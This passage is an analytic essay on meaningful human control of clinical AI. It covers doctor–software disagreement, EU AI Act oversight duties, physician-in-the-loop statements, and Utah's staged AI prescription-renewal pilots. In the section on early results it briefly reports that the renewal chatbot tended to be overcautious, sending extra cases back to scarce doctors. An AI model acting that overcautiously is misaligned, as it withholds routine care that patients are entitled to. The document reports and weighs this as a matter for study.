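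Ficuciello and her co-authors use "meaningful" to rule out arrangements in which the human approves the robot's actions without the time or grounds for an informed judgement. They divide the duties of control among doctors, other staff, hospitals, insurers, engineers and manufacturers, according to each party's competence. A surgeon might be responsible for damage that an autonomous robot causes if she neglected her duties, but could rebut the accusation if she carried them out carefully. A written specification therefore protects doctors as well as patients. Patients may also need to know when the surgeon can override the robot, especially in the early years, when nobody has reliable statistics on how it will behave.

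Software that gives advice varies in a similar way. *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes systems that serve as a tool, much like a stethoscope, from more integrated, quasi-autonomous systems and from fully automated ones. For the blood thinner, a conventional tool would calculate the woman's risk when her doctor asked. An integrated system might search the records of every patient in the practice, order missing blood tests and write its recommendation into the file before the appointment. A fully automated system would issue the prescription. The integrated system makes part of the decision before the doctor opens the file, because it selects which patients the doctor sees, and control over the prescription would not help a patient the search had missed.

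Braun and colleagues' own proposal covers law, data and the authority of clinicians. The legal options include strict liability, compulsory insurance, a mandatory human in the loop and legal personhood for AI systems. They don't choose among these options, but would judge each by whether it promotes human control. They also suggest that regulators could require evidence that a system improves patients' outcomes. On data, they want patients to be "comanagers" of the information about them. The 79-year-old woman might then notice that her record still lists a stroke that later turned out to be a migraine.

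The strand on clinicians' authority is the most difficult. If people expect a great deal from a system, a doctor may find it hard to leave it unused or to decide against it. Braun and colleagues argue that whether this pressure undermines control depends on how strong the evidence is that relying on the system serves the patient better than the alternatives. Even when that evidence is strong, they want clinicians and patients to deliberate together about the remaining risks. They don't specify who would check that this deliberation takes place once the system is in daily use.

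### How much authority the doctor needs

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that a doctor's freedom to depart from good advice is only a means to the patient's good. General rules can't cover every patient's circumstances, so someone must be able to adapt them. A patient may refuse treatment for a poor reason or for none, because it is her life, but a doctor has no comparable right to be arbitrary. If a technology served patients better than the doctor's discretion did, limiting that discretion would be justified and perhaps obligatory.

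Funer and Wiesing thought in 2024 that doctors still needed this discretion because AI systems were trained on biased data, picked up misleading correlations and often could not show the basis for a recommendation. Their case for the doctor's authority therefore weakens as systems improve. They set three conditions for exercising that authority for as long as the case holds.

- Information: the doctor knows enough about the system and its output to judge whether it suits this patient. She does not always need to know why a recommendation works, since medicine has long relied on treatments that trials support and nobody can fully explain. An explanation does help her notice when a patient differs from those in the training data.
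- Competence: she can weigh the output against clinical guidelines and her own experience, and can discuss the result with the patient. This includes knowing how poor input affects accuracy, and watching the system's performance over time.
- Voluntariness: she can depart from the output when she has good reason. A hospital can take this freedom away without ever ordering anyone to obey. Staff shortages, payments tied to compliance and the fear of lawsuits can turn recommendations into what Funer and Wiesing call "quasi-commands". A doctor with ten minutes for two hundred results is not free in this sense, however good her training.

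Omeljančiuk and colleagues turn similar concerns into five requirements meant to go beyond the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act mandates. They apply these requirements to image analysis, decision support and generative tools such as those that write notes.

| Requirement | Image analysis | Decision support | Generative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | The radiologist reads the image in the light of the patient's history | A risk score counts as evidence, and the doctor may choose another treatment | The doctor corrects the draft and remains the author of the record |
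| No forced automation | The software doesn't demand reasons only from radiologists who disagree with it | Doctors face no penalty for a justified departure from the highlighted option | Doctors face no pressure to accept text because reviewing it takes longer |
| Traceability and explainability | The doctor knows the tested accuracy, the known failures and whose images trained the software | The doctor knows which inputs are estimates, what the result assumes and whether it describes this patient or a population | The doctor knows what the tool may have left out or reworded |
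| Transparency towards patients | Patients learn that AI contributed to the reading, and how much | Patients learn that AI helped to produce the recommendation, what the alternatives are and that their values decide | Patients know whether AI is processing the consultation and what will happen to the record |
| Retaining clinical authority | The radiologist decides whether to consult the tool | The doctor decides whether to follow the suggested treatment | The doctor decides whether to rely on the summary |

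The ban on forced automation covers interfaces that make a finding harder to reject than to accept, which a right to overrule does not address. If accepting a finding takes one click and rejecting it takes a written paragraph, a tired radiologist will accept more findings, although she is formally free to reject them all. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want departing from a finding to be as easy as accepting it. They point out that a warning about automation bias does little good when accepting is the easiest option.

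The requirement to retain clinical authority is more contentious. It lets doctors choose among the tools their institution provides, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that patients should not be able to limit this choice through their right of consent. On their view, the 79-year-old woman may refuse the blood thinner, but she may not insist that her doctor work without the software. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea of patients as co-managers, which Braun and colleagues extended to the processes that use a patient's data.

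The two accounts of the doctor's authority also disagree about what should happen when that authority conflicts with other aims. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that a technical or institutional demand must yield if it undermines the clinician's ability to act as a moral agent, because they see medicine as a moral relationship with a particular person. Funer and Wiesing would ask what is best for the patient. Suppose a hospital found that patients died more often when junior doctors overruled its sepsis alarm at night, and it forbade them to do so. The rule restricts the doctors' judgement, so it would fare badly under the five requirements. Funer and Wiesing could accept it if the evidence was sound and the rule allowed for unusual patients, which is an easier position to defend to someone who might have sepsis.

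Omeljančiuk and colleagues make hospital boards, professional societies, licensing authorities and individual departments responsible for putting the requirements into practice. Traceability would let someone reconstruct a decision later, but none of the five requirements specifies who should do this. All these proposals are least developed on who checks decisions afterwards.

### When doctor and system disagree

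A specification of control has to set out whose view prevails when the doctor and the system disagree, and who owes an explanation to whom. Almost any specification will seem to work while they agree.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between a doctor and the software she uses as a second opinion on three patients with possible breast cancer. In the first, a mistake, the doctor copies down the patient's earlier treatment wrongly and so plans the wrong therapy, which the software's result reveals. In the second, a malfunction, the software misreads the images and reports very late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. In the third, the doctor finds no cancer and the software finds an early one, but neither has made an identifiable error. Kempt and colleagues reserve the word "disagreement" for this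 third kind. A mistake or malfunction is resolved once someone finds the error, but the doctor has to look for one before she can know which kind of conflict she faces.

On this account, a disagreement between a doctor and the software is meaningful only if the doctor can understand how the software's suggestion came about well enough to see it as a reasonable assessment of the evidence. Otherwise she is like someone arguing with an opponent who insists on a claim and refuses to give reasons.

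Kempt and colleagues foresee two bad effects if hospitals have no rules for disagreements between doctors and machines. Doctors may stop proposing unusual diagnoses, because being wrong has worse consequences for them when the machine was right. Or they may look at the machine's answer first and adjust their own to match, which avoids disagreement but means they no longer give an independent opinion.

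Kempt and colleagues give the doctor the last word, including a "prerogative to be wrong", because software can't bear responsibility for a bad outcome. She must still have reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion, as she would for dismissing a colleague's opinion. They initially worried that the burden of proof would shift to doctors, but they accept that part of it does. They argue that the duty is ethical and doesn't imply that the software knows better, though this distinction may not matter much to a doctor who has to fill in a form justifying her decision. They also separate responsibility from blame. If two doctors make the same wrong diagnosis and only one consulted the software, both are responsible, but the one who consulted it deserves less blame.

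Braun and colleagues doubt that a doctor who decides against a system is deviating from anything, because there is often no single correct course. Kempt and colleagues reply that doctors will experience such conflicts as disagreements anyway, and that a clinic's rules have to deal with this. Both points apply to the blood thinner, since two reasonable doctors could differ over it and the one who differs from the software may still feel that she has to defend herself.

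Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a more definite rule. Medicine already uses second opinions, and the law sometimes requires them, as in German breast cancer screening, where a second expert checks the first doctor's reading. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons, and either may change her mind. Software can't take part in this exchange. Techniques can highlight which features influenced its output, but the doctor has to interpret them herself. Kempt and Nagel conclude that software can confirm a doctor's diagnosis, with nothing further required of her, but can't settle a dispute about it, so if the software contradicts her, she must ask another doctor.

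Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They think the first doctor must not simply adopt the diagnosis, since her colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems right, although she would surely be wise to treat it as evidence that she had missed something.

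The rule saves labour because a second doctor reviews only disputed cases. It fails if the doctor consults the software first and works backwards to a diagnosis that fits. In a short companion piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel suggest software that only reacts to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, along with an appeal to professional ethics. They also limit the rule to places with enough doctors. Where there are none, they think the need for some diagnosis outweighs the worry about responsibility.

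The weak point of Kempt and Nagel's rule is its assumption that agreement between doctor and software needs no scrutiny. Jongsma and Sand objected in a 2022 reply, *Agree to disagree*, that agreement should need as much justification as disagreement. Doctor and software may agree for different reasons, and both may be wrong. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and co-authors that such "false confirmation" affects between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. None of these errors would reach a second doctor under the rule.

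Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, reject the search for a single rule. In their example, an imaginary system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a 75-year-old patient with a small lung clot, kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. The doctor, who has heard about the patient's bad experiences with such drugs, prefers to wait and watch.

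Pozzi and colleagues test three approaches on this case. Some philosophers would have the doctor defer to the system if it is at least as accurate as she is, but the system lacks the information the patient has given her. Many guidelines give her the power to overrule the system without specifying when she should use it. Kempt and Nagel's rule would bring in a second doctor, but this would take time that someone with a clot in the lung may not have, and the second doctor might recommend another treatment. This last objection only partly applies, because Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnosis. A treatment decision leaves more room for compromise. The doctor in the example might settle on a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the system had proposed.

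When a doctor and a system disagree, Pozzi and colleagues would ask where the disagreement comes from rather than who has more authority. The two may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or serve different values. Pozzi and colleagues infer that no standard protocol could handle every case. A hospital can accept this and still specify who decides, how quickly, and what the doctor must record. The source of the disagreement can also help determine who must justify what.

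### The blood thinner worked through

All the figures in this example are invented. The software estimates that among 1,000 patients like the 79-year-old woman, 50 would have a stroke in the coming year without the drug and 20 with it. Serious bleeding would affect 10 without the drug and 25 with it. The drug would therefore prevent 30 strokes and cause 15 serious bleeds.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how bad each event is. If a serious bleed is *w* times as bad as a stroke, the drug does more good than harm when 15*w* < 30, or *w* < 2. Software that treats the two events as equally bad will recommend the drug to every patient with these figures. That recommendation contains a value judgement, and a patient who thinks a serious bleed is three times as bad as a stroke would have good reason to refuse the drug.

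The doctor asks the woman what she is afraid of. She imagines falling in the bathroom, bleeding, and lying there until somebody misses her. The doctor points out something she had not considered, that living alone makes a stroke worse as well, because nobody would call an ambulance, and that a disabling stroke could mean leaving her home. She also mentions that she takes ibuprofen for her knee most days. She buys it without a prescription, so it isn't in her record, and it makes bleeding more likely in people on blood thinners. Suppose that with ibuprofen the drug would cause 25 extra bleeds per 1,000 patients instead of 15. The break-even value of *w* would fall from 2 to 1.2, and even a moderate fear of bleeding could reasonably lead her to decline the drug. If she changes to a safer painkiller, the break-even value returns to 2.

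The software could not take the ibuprofen into account because nobody had entered it. Control over the decision required someone to find out about the ibuprofen and the doctor to learn of it in time. A nurse could have asked, or a chatbot that took the woman's history the evening before, so this doesn't show that the doctor herself had to ask.

The practice could replace its one-line rule with the following specification.

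- Who: the woman decides whether to take the drug. Her doctor decides whether to recommend and prescribe it. The practice's senior partner decides whether the practice uses the software, and for which patients, and can suspend it the same day.
- What: the doctor controls the prescription, which the software can't send by itself. The senior partner controls the level of risk at which the software recommends the drug, and the maker may not change it without her agreement.
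- When: the senior partner sets these terms before anyone uses the software. In the consultation, the doctor notes a provisional view before she opens the recommendation. The woman may take a week to think. Her doctor reopens the question after three months, or sooner if she falls or bleeds.
- With what information: the doctor sees the risks with and without the drug, how many people over 75 were in the training data, and the assumption that patients take every tablet. A frightened patient may skip doses and lose much of the benefit. The woman hears the same figures in plain words, learns that software produced them, and hears what else she could do.
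- Who checks: every three months, a pharmacist from outside the practice examines a sample of cases, including those in which the doctor followed the software. Checking only the departures would put pressure on doctors to agree, and it would miss false confirmation. The pharmacist counts strokes and bleeds, looks at whether doctors recorded their own view first, and reports to the senior partner.

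This specification meets most of Funer and Wiesing's conditions and adds the check that the other proposals lack. However, the provisional note and the longer conversation take perhaps ten minutes, and if the practice can't give doctors that time, they will have control in name only.

How a disagreement is handled can depend on its source. If the doctor doubts the software's estimate because it counted the migraine as a stroke, the dispute is about evidence, and she should correct the record and run the calculation again. If instead she accepts the figures but never likes to give blood thinners to old people who live alone, while the woman would be glad to have one, the doctor is substituting her own weighing of the risks for her patient's. She should justify this to the woman and consult a colleague. Finally, suppose the woman changes her painkiller, understands the figures and still refuses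 the blood thinner. Even if the software's estimate favors the drug and the doctor agrees, the decision should follow the woman's values. Her refusal doesn't need a second doctor's approval, and the doctor only has to record what they discussed.

If the woman refuses the drug and later has a stroke, the pharmacist can learn from the notes what she knew and why she refused. The doctor will have to explain her own part in the decision, but she won't deserve blame for respecting the refusal. The doctor would deserve blame if the notes showed that she had accepted a frightened "no" in thirty seconds, without mentioning the risk of stroke or asking about other medicines.

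## What law and medical bodies require, and the Utah prescribing trials

The practice in the last example wrote its own rules for the blood thinner. Lawmakers, medical associations and regulators are also writing rules, and they disagree about whether a doctor must review every case.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The retinal test and the blood-thinner software would qualify. The Act separately lists other high-risk uses, including software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A tool that only turns a consultation into notes will usually be in neither category.

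Article 14 sets out what makers must do. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The maker may build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees the system must be able to:

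- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 applies to whoever uses the system professionally, usually a hospital or practice. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and alert the maker and the authorities if it appears dangerous.

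The Act describes what the person assigned to oversee the system must be able to do, and makes other people responsible for ensuring that she can. It does not list duties for her or require her to approve each result. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The eye clinic where no doctor looks at the photographs could therefore comply, provided its medical director can monitor the software and stop it.

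Neither article binds the makers or users of AI medical devices yet. Under the original Act, both would have applied to these devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where these articles would not apply directly and device law would set the requirements instead.

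### Safe to oversee and right for the patient

A system can satisfy both articles and still make a bad recommendation for a particular patient. The maker could document its software well and the practice could train its doctors well, yet recommending a blood thinner could still be bad for the 79-year-old woman if nobody asked about her ibuprofen. The Act requires that a competent person can oversee the system safely, but meaningful human control also requires that the woman's reasons can change her treatment.

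The Act gives patients a small role. Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to tell people when a system is helping to make decisions about them, but only if it is on the separate list. This requirement covers software that ranks patients in the emergency queue, but not software that recommends drugs. National law on consent may fill that gap.

### Accountability without control

A doctor who could have overridden a system but did not is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over how the technology behaved. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the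 autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

Critics fear that the Act will put doctors in the same position. Every ability listed in Article 14 could later serve as evidence against a doctor who was supposed to have it. If the maker warned her about automation bias and gave her an override button, a hospital's lawyers can ask why she didn't use it. Article 26 entitles her to "support" but doesn't mention time, so the doctor who signs two hundred results in ten minutes might still have the training, competence and formal authority that the article requires.

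Defenders of the Act can reply that it is a product law and was not meant to regulate all of medical practice. Article 26 leaves users' other legal duties in place. National law still governs malpractice and consent, and data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A new European directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective software will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence, and a court may presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

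This reply works well for compensation, since a patient with a claim against the maker has less need to pursue the doctor. But the doctor may still face a disciplinary hearing. The legislation also has a gap, because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a second directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI. And none of these laws limits how many results an employer may give a doctor to check in an hour.

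### What medical associations want

Medical associations go further than the Act and want a doctor involved in each case. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) replaced its *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019). The central principle of the 2025 statement is the "physician-in-the-loop". A licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect a patient's care. The physician must always bear final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy.

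The statement's more permissive preamble accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently as long as humans remain accountable. Reading retinal photographs is surely such a task, but software can't do it independently if a physician must review every output first. The two passages are consistent only if "independently" means that the software works alone until a physician checks the result.

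The World Medical Association wants developers, physicians and health care organisations to share liability in proportion to their part in designing, deploying and using the system. Doctors would keep final authority over the decision without bearing all the liability for errors, which is fair where the error lies in a design they could not inspect. But a hospital or software company could quote a statement that final accountability "must always lie with the physician" to shift blame onto the doctor.

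The American Medical Association's 2026 report, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, examined physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care. The association's separate liability framework called for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Under its more specific 2019 policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and insure against it, and an organisation that requires doctors to use a system should be liable if that requirement stops them from preventing harm. These proposals match liability to control much more closely than a rule that the doctor is always liable.

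On 1 October 2026 the association joined five others in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The five represent family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists and surgeons. The profession prefers the word "augmented", which the World Medical Association says presents AI as an extension of clinical expertise and reinforces the physician's role as final decision-maker.

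Doctors' and patients' interests mostly coincide here, because both suffer when a hospital pushes doctors to approve results they have not read. Their interests can differ over who reviews the results. A rule that only a physician may review AI outputs reserves work for physicians as well as protecting patients. Utah already lets nurse practitioners, pharmacists and physician assistants prescribe in some circumstances, and a pharmacist might review a renewal of blood pressure tablets as well as a physician would.

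Doctors' and patients' interests can also conflict over the use of data. Software can record how often each doctor overrules it and what happens to the patients afterwards. The World Medical Association wants employers to use such data only for purposes the doctors have agreed to, and never to penalise them. This protects doctors from surveillance and crude quotas, but a patient might well want a hospital to act if one doctor keeps rejecting correct warnings.

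The statement favours patients over doctors on one point, which is that patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for an assessment by humans only. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would not let patients limit the doctor's choice of tools this way.

### The Utah trials

Utah is testing what happens when doctors gradually stop reviewing each case. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with a possible extension, if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened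 to patients in January 2026.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, recent illness, blood tests, and other medicines and supplements. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as a strong opioid. Patients can ask for a doctor at any time, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to a doctor.

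The original list of 192 drugs and combinations included two blood thinners for atrial fibrillation. The 79-year-old woman could have used the service if she had lived in Utah and already been taking one of them.

Press accounts conflict over how much doctors do. In *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, Constantin (2026) wrote in July that the chatbot was renewing prescriptions without a doctor. But the Utah Department of Commerce had written in a letter of 21 April, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a licensed physician reviewed and approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that this was still true in July, although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

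Under the agreement, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a sample of 5–10% each month. The state later changed the first phase so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, therefore gives the figure as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The state also removed two drugs from the list, a headache medicine containing butalbital and the heart drug flecainide.

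A second company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce gives numerical thresholds for the company's progress. Legion's software must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

The acne trial goes further because the software diagnoses patients and starts treatment. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 6 October that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. One, run by Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams to adults based on photographs of the face and answers to set questions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The software may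 choose only from approved topical treatments and must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant, are breastfeeding or have severe acne.

Accounts of its stages differ too. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians then conduct daily reviews of prescriptions already issued to 500 patients, and finally they check a weekly sample. The state's own account requires two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits in the third. In both accounts, review takes place before prescriptions are issued, then afterwards, and finally covers only a sample. The table follows the state's documents.

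| Stage | Doctronic: renewals of common drugs | Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A doctor approves every renewal before it goes out, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | A doctor reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes out; agreement must exceed 98% | Two doctors approve every prescription before it goes out; agreement must reach 95%, with no missed exclusion, over hundreds of cases |
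| Second | Doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Doctors review the next 1,000 requests afterwards; agreement must exceed 99% | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
| Third | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a random sample each month | Doctors audit at least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

Utah assures patients in its general guidance that a clinician reviews an AI tool's diagnostic work before it changes anyone's care, but for acne this is true only of the first stage.

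### Early results and the medical board's objection

Before the trial, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included its two founders. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care is a poor test for renewals, however, because it involves problems such as sore throats that need treatment once. A patient who has taken the same heart drug for six years needs someone to notice if her kidney function has changed.

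About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the software disagreed, reviewers rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

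The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, also reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the software tended to be overcautious. The agreement is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the doctors had reached their own decisions before seeing the software's answer. Too much caution is safer than too little, but it sends more patients back to doctors, whose shortage the pilot is supposed to relieve.

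The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for an immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. It had learned of the agreement only after the service had started. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic maintains in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both may be right if the board is describing what doctors should do and the company what they often do.

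The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That review addressed the immediate danger, but the board's objection applies most strongly to the later phases, when a doctor would no longer approve every renewal. The board has since set up a working group on AI, which meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals.

Federal law is also unsettled. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

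### Tracking at each stage

In the first stage, a doctor can make the result respond to the relevant reasons. If a patient on a blood thinner tells the chatbot that her stools have turned black, a sign of bleeding in the gut, the doctor can stop the renewal. But the doctor relies on what the chatbot has collected, and won't learn about a fall if the chatbot never asked about falls. Under the agreement, reviewers assess the accuracy of the history, which is hard to do without speaking to the patient.

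This control depends on the doctor reading the case. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned Utah that supervision can become a rubber stamp when clinicians are under pressure to review many cases. It wants medical boards to require records of when clinicians override the software. The two reviewers in the acne trial offer more protection than one if each reviews cases independently, but less if each expects the other to catch the mistakes.

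In the second stage, a doctor can correct the software's decision only after it takes effect. How much control this leaves the doctor depends on the drug and the length of the delay. A week on an unsuitable acne cream may cause a rash, but a week on a blood thinner could kill a patient who has begun to bleed. In its letter, the Department of Commerce promises review "soon after" a renewal, but for blood thinners it would need to specify a number of hours.

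The first stage also has to show that the second is safe, and 250 cases are few for this purpose. If the software made a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 renewals, the chance of seeing no such error in 250 renewals would be 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a perfect first stage would not rule out that error rate. A run of 1,000 renewals without a dangerous error would make that rate very unlikely, but software with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 37% chance of producing such a run. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each drug group helps, because errors confined to one group could be missed if most of the renewals were for safer drugs.

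Agreement thresholds also give every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns a trivial matter or a missed suicide risk. With Legion's threshold of more than 98%, the software can advance after four disagreements of any kind in 250 cases. The acne trial deals with this better, since a single missed exclusion stops the software from advancing, whatever the overall agreement rate.

In the third stage, most renewals go out without a doctor's review. A doctor who reviews a 5% sample will miss 19 out of 20 errors, so sampling can't protect individual patients, but it can slowly reveal a pattern. If the software handled 5,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, a 5% sample would have about a 22% chance of including at least one error in a given month, and about a 95% chance over a year. By the end of that year, about 60 patients would have received a wrong renewal.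 Doctors could do better with the same effort if they reviewed more renewals for blood thinners and fewer for antihistamines.

Tracking in the third stage therefore depends on the list of drugs, the chatbot's questions, the rules for referral and the patient's right to ask for a doctor. Doctors can set all of these up in advance to respond to good reasons. The right to ask for a doctor matters most to patients with unusual reasons, but it helps only those who know their case is unusual. A patient who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with her blood thinner, for example, has no reason to ask.

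### Who answers for a renewal

Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name. According to the office's public guidance, this guarantees that a practitioner is accountable for every order, and the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched".

The Doctronic agreement is less reassuring. In it, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the software solely by being the named prescriber and who doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. A physician can therefore contribute only her name and be shielded from discipline under those rules. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because she has little control and the state has reduced her accountability to match. The promise might not cover a first-stage reviewer who carelessly approved a dangerous renewal, since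 she would have done more than lend her name.

Under the agreement, patients keep all their legal remedies against the company, including the right to sue. The company is fully responsible for monitoring its system, and the state requires companies in the programme to insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. But as with the maker of the retinal software, a promise to pay doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in JAMA Health Forum found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but unresolved questions about accountability.

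Tracing could succeed at every stage if a physician at the company took on the role that the medical director has in the eye clinic. The state's guidance allows this by letting physicians approve renewals through a protocol they set for the software. However, the agreement does not ensure that the named prescriber is this physician. Scale also makes tracing harder. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he expects automation to let doctors manage thousands more patients than they do now.

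Doctronic promises to log every decision, which would let an investigator reconstruct what happened, but the agreement exempts its software from telehealth providers' usual duty to make medical records available to patients. Public Citizen argues that without such records, harmed patients may struggle to find out who was responsible. The state has since listed better record-keeping and continuity of care among its improvements to the pilot.

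### Where no doctor is available

The best argument for these trials is that many patients have no doctor to review their prescriptions. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and some counties have none. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. If a man's blood pressure tablets run out and the next appointment is in six weeks, a rule that a doctor must approve the renewal may leave him untreated until then. It is unfair to judge the software against a careful doctor he can't see, because his alternative is to go without tablets.

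Public Citizen replies that shortages cannot justify weaker safeguards. That is too strong as a general rule. Safeguards exist to prevent harm, so if one causes more harm than it prevents for some group of patients, that is a reason to change it for them.

A better reply is that the trials are also open to patients who have a doctor. Suppose, for illustration, that a lapse in treatment seriously harms 10 in 1,000 patients, a renewal by software harms 1 in 1,000, and a renewal by a doctor harms 1 in 2,000. If *p* is the share of users whose treatment would otherwise have lapsed, the service reduces harm overall when 10*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) > 1, or when *p* is above about 5%. The access argument could therefore succeed even if most users had a doctor. But supporting it requires evidence about who the users are, and Utah had none to report in the spring. A service that requires a smartphone, an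 online account and proof of identity may not reach the people who most lack care.

The argument against requiring a physician in the loop is stronger in poor countries. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of human readers for chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. Many places where tuberculosis is common have X-ray machines but hardly any radiologists, so requiring a physician would leave X-rays unread. Kempt and Nagel made a similar exception to their rule on second opinions. The World Medical Association calls for AI suited to the needs and means of low-resource settings, but its physician-in-the-loop principle makes no exception for places without physicians.

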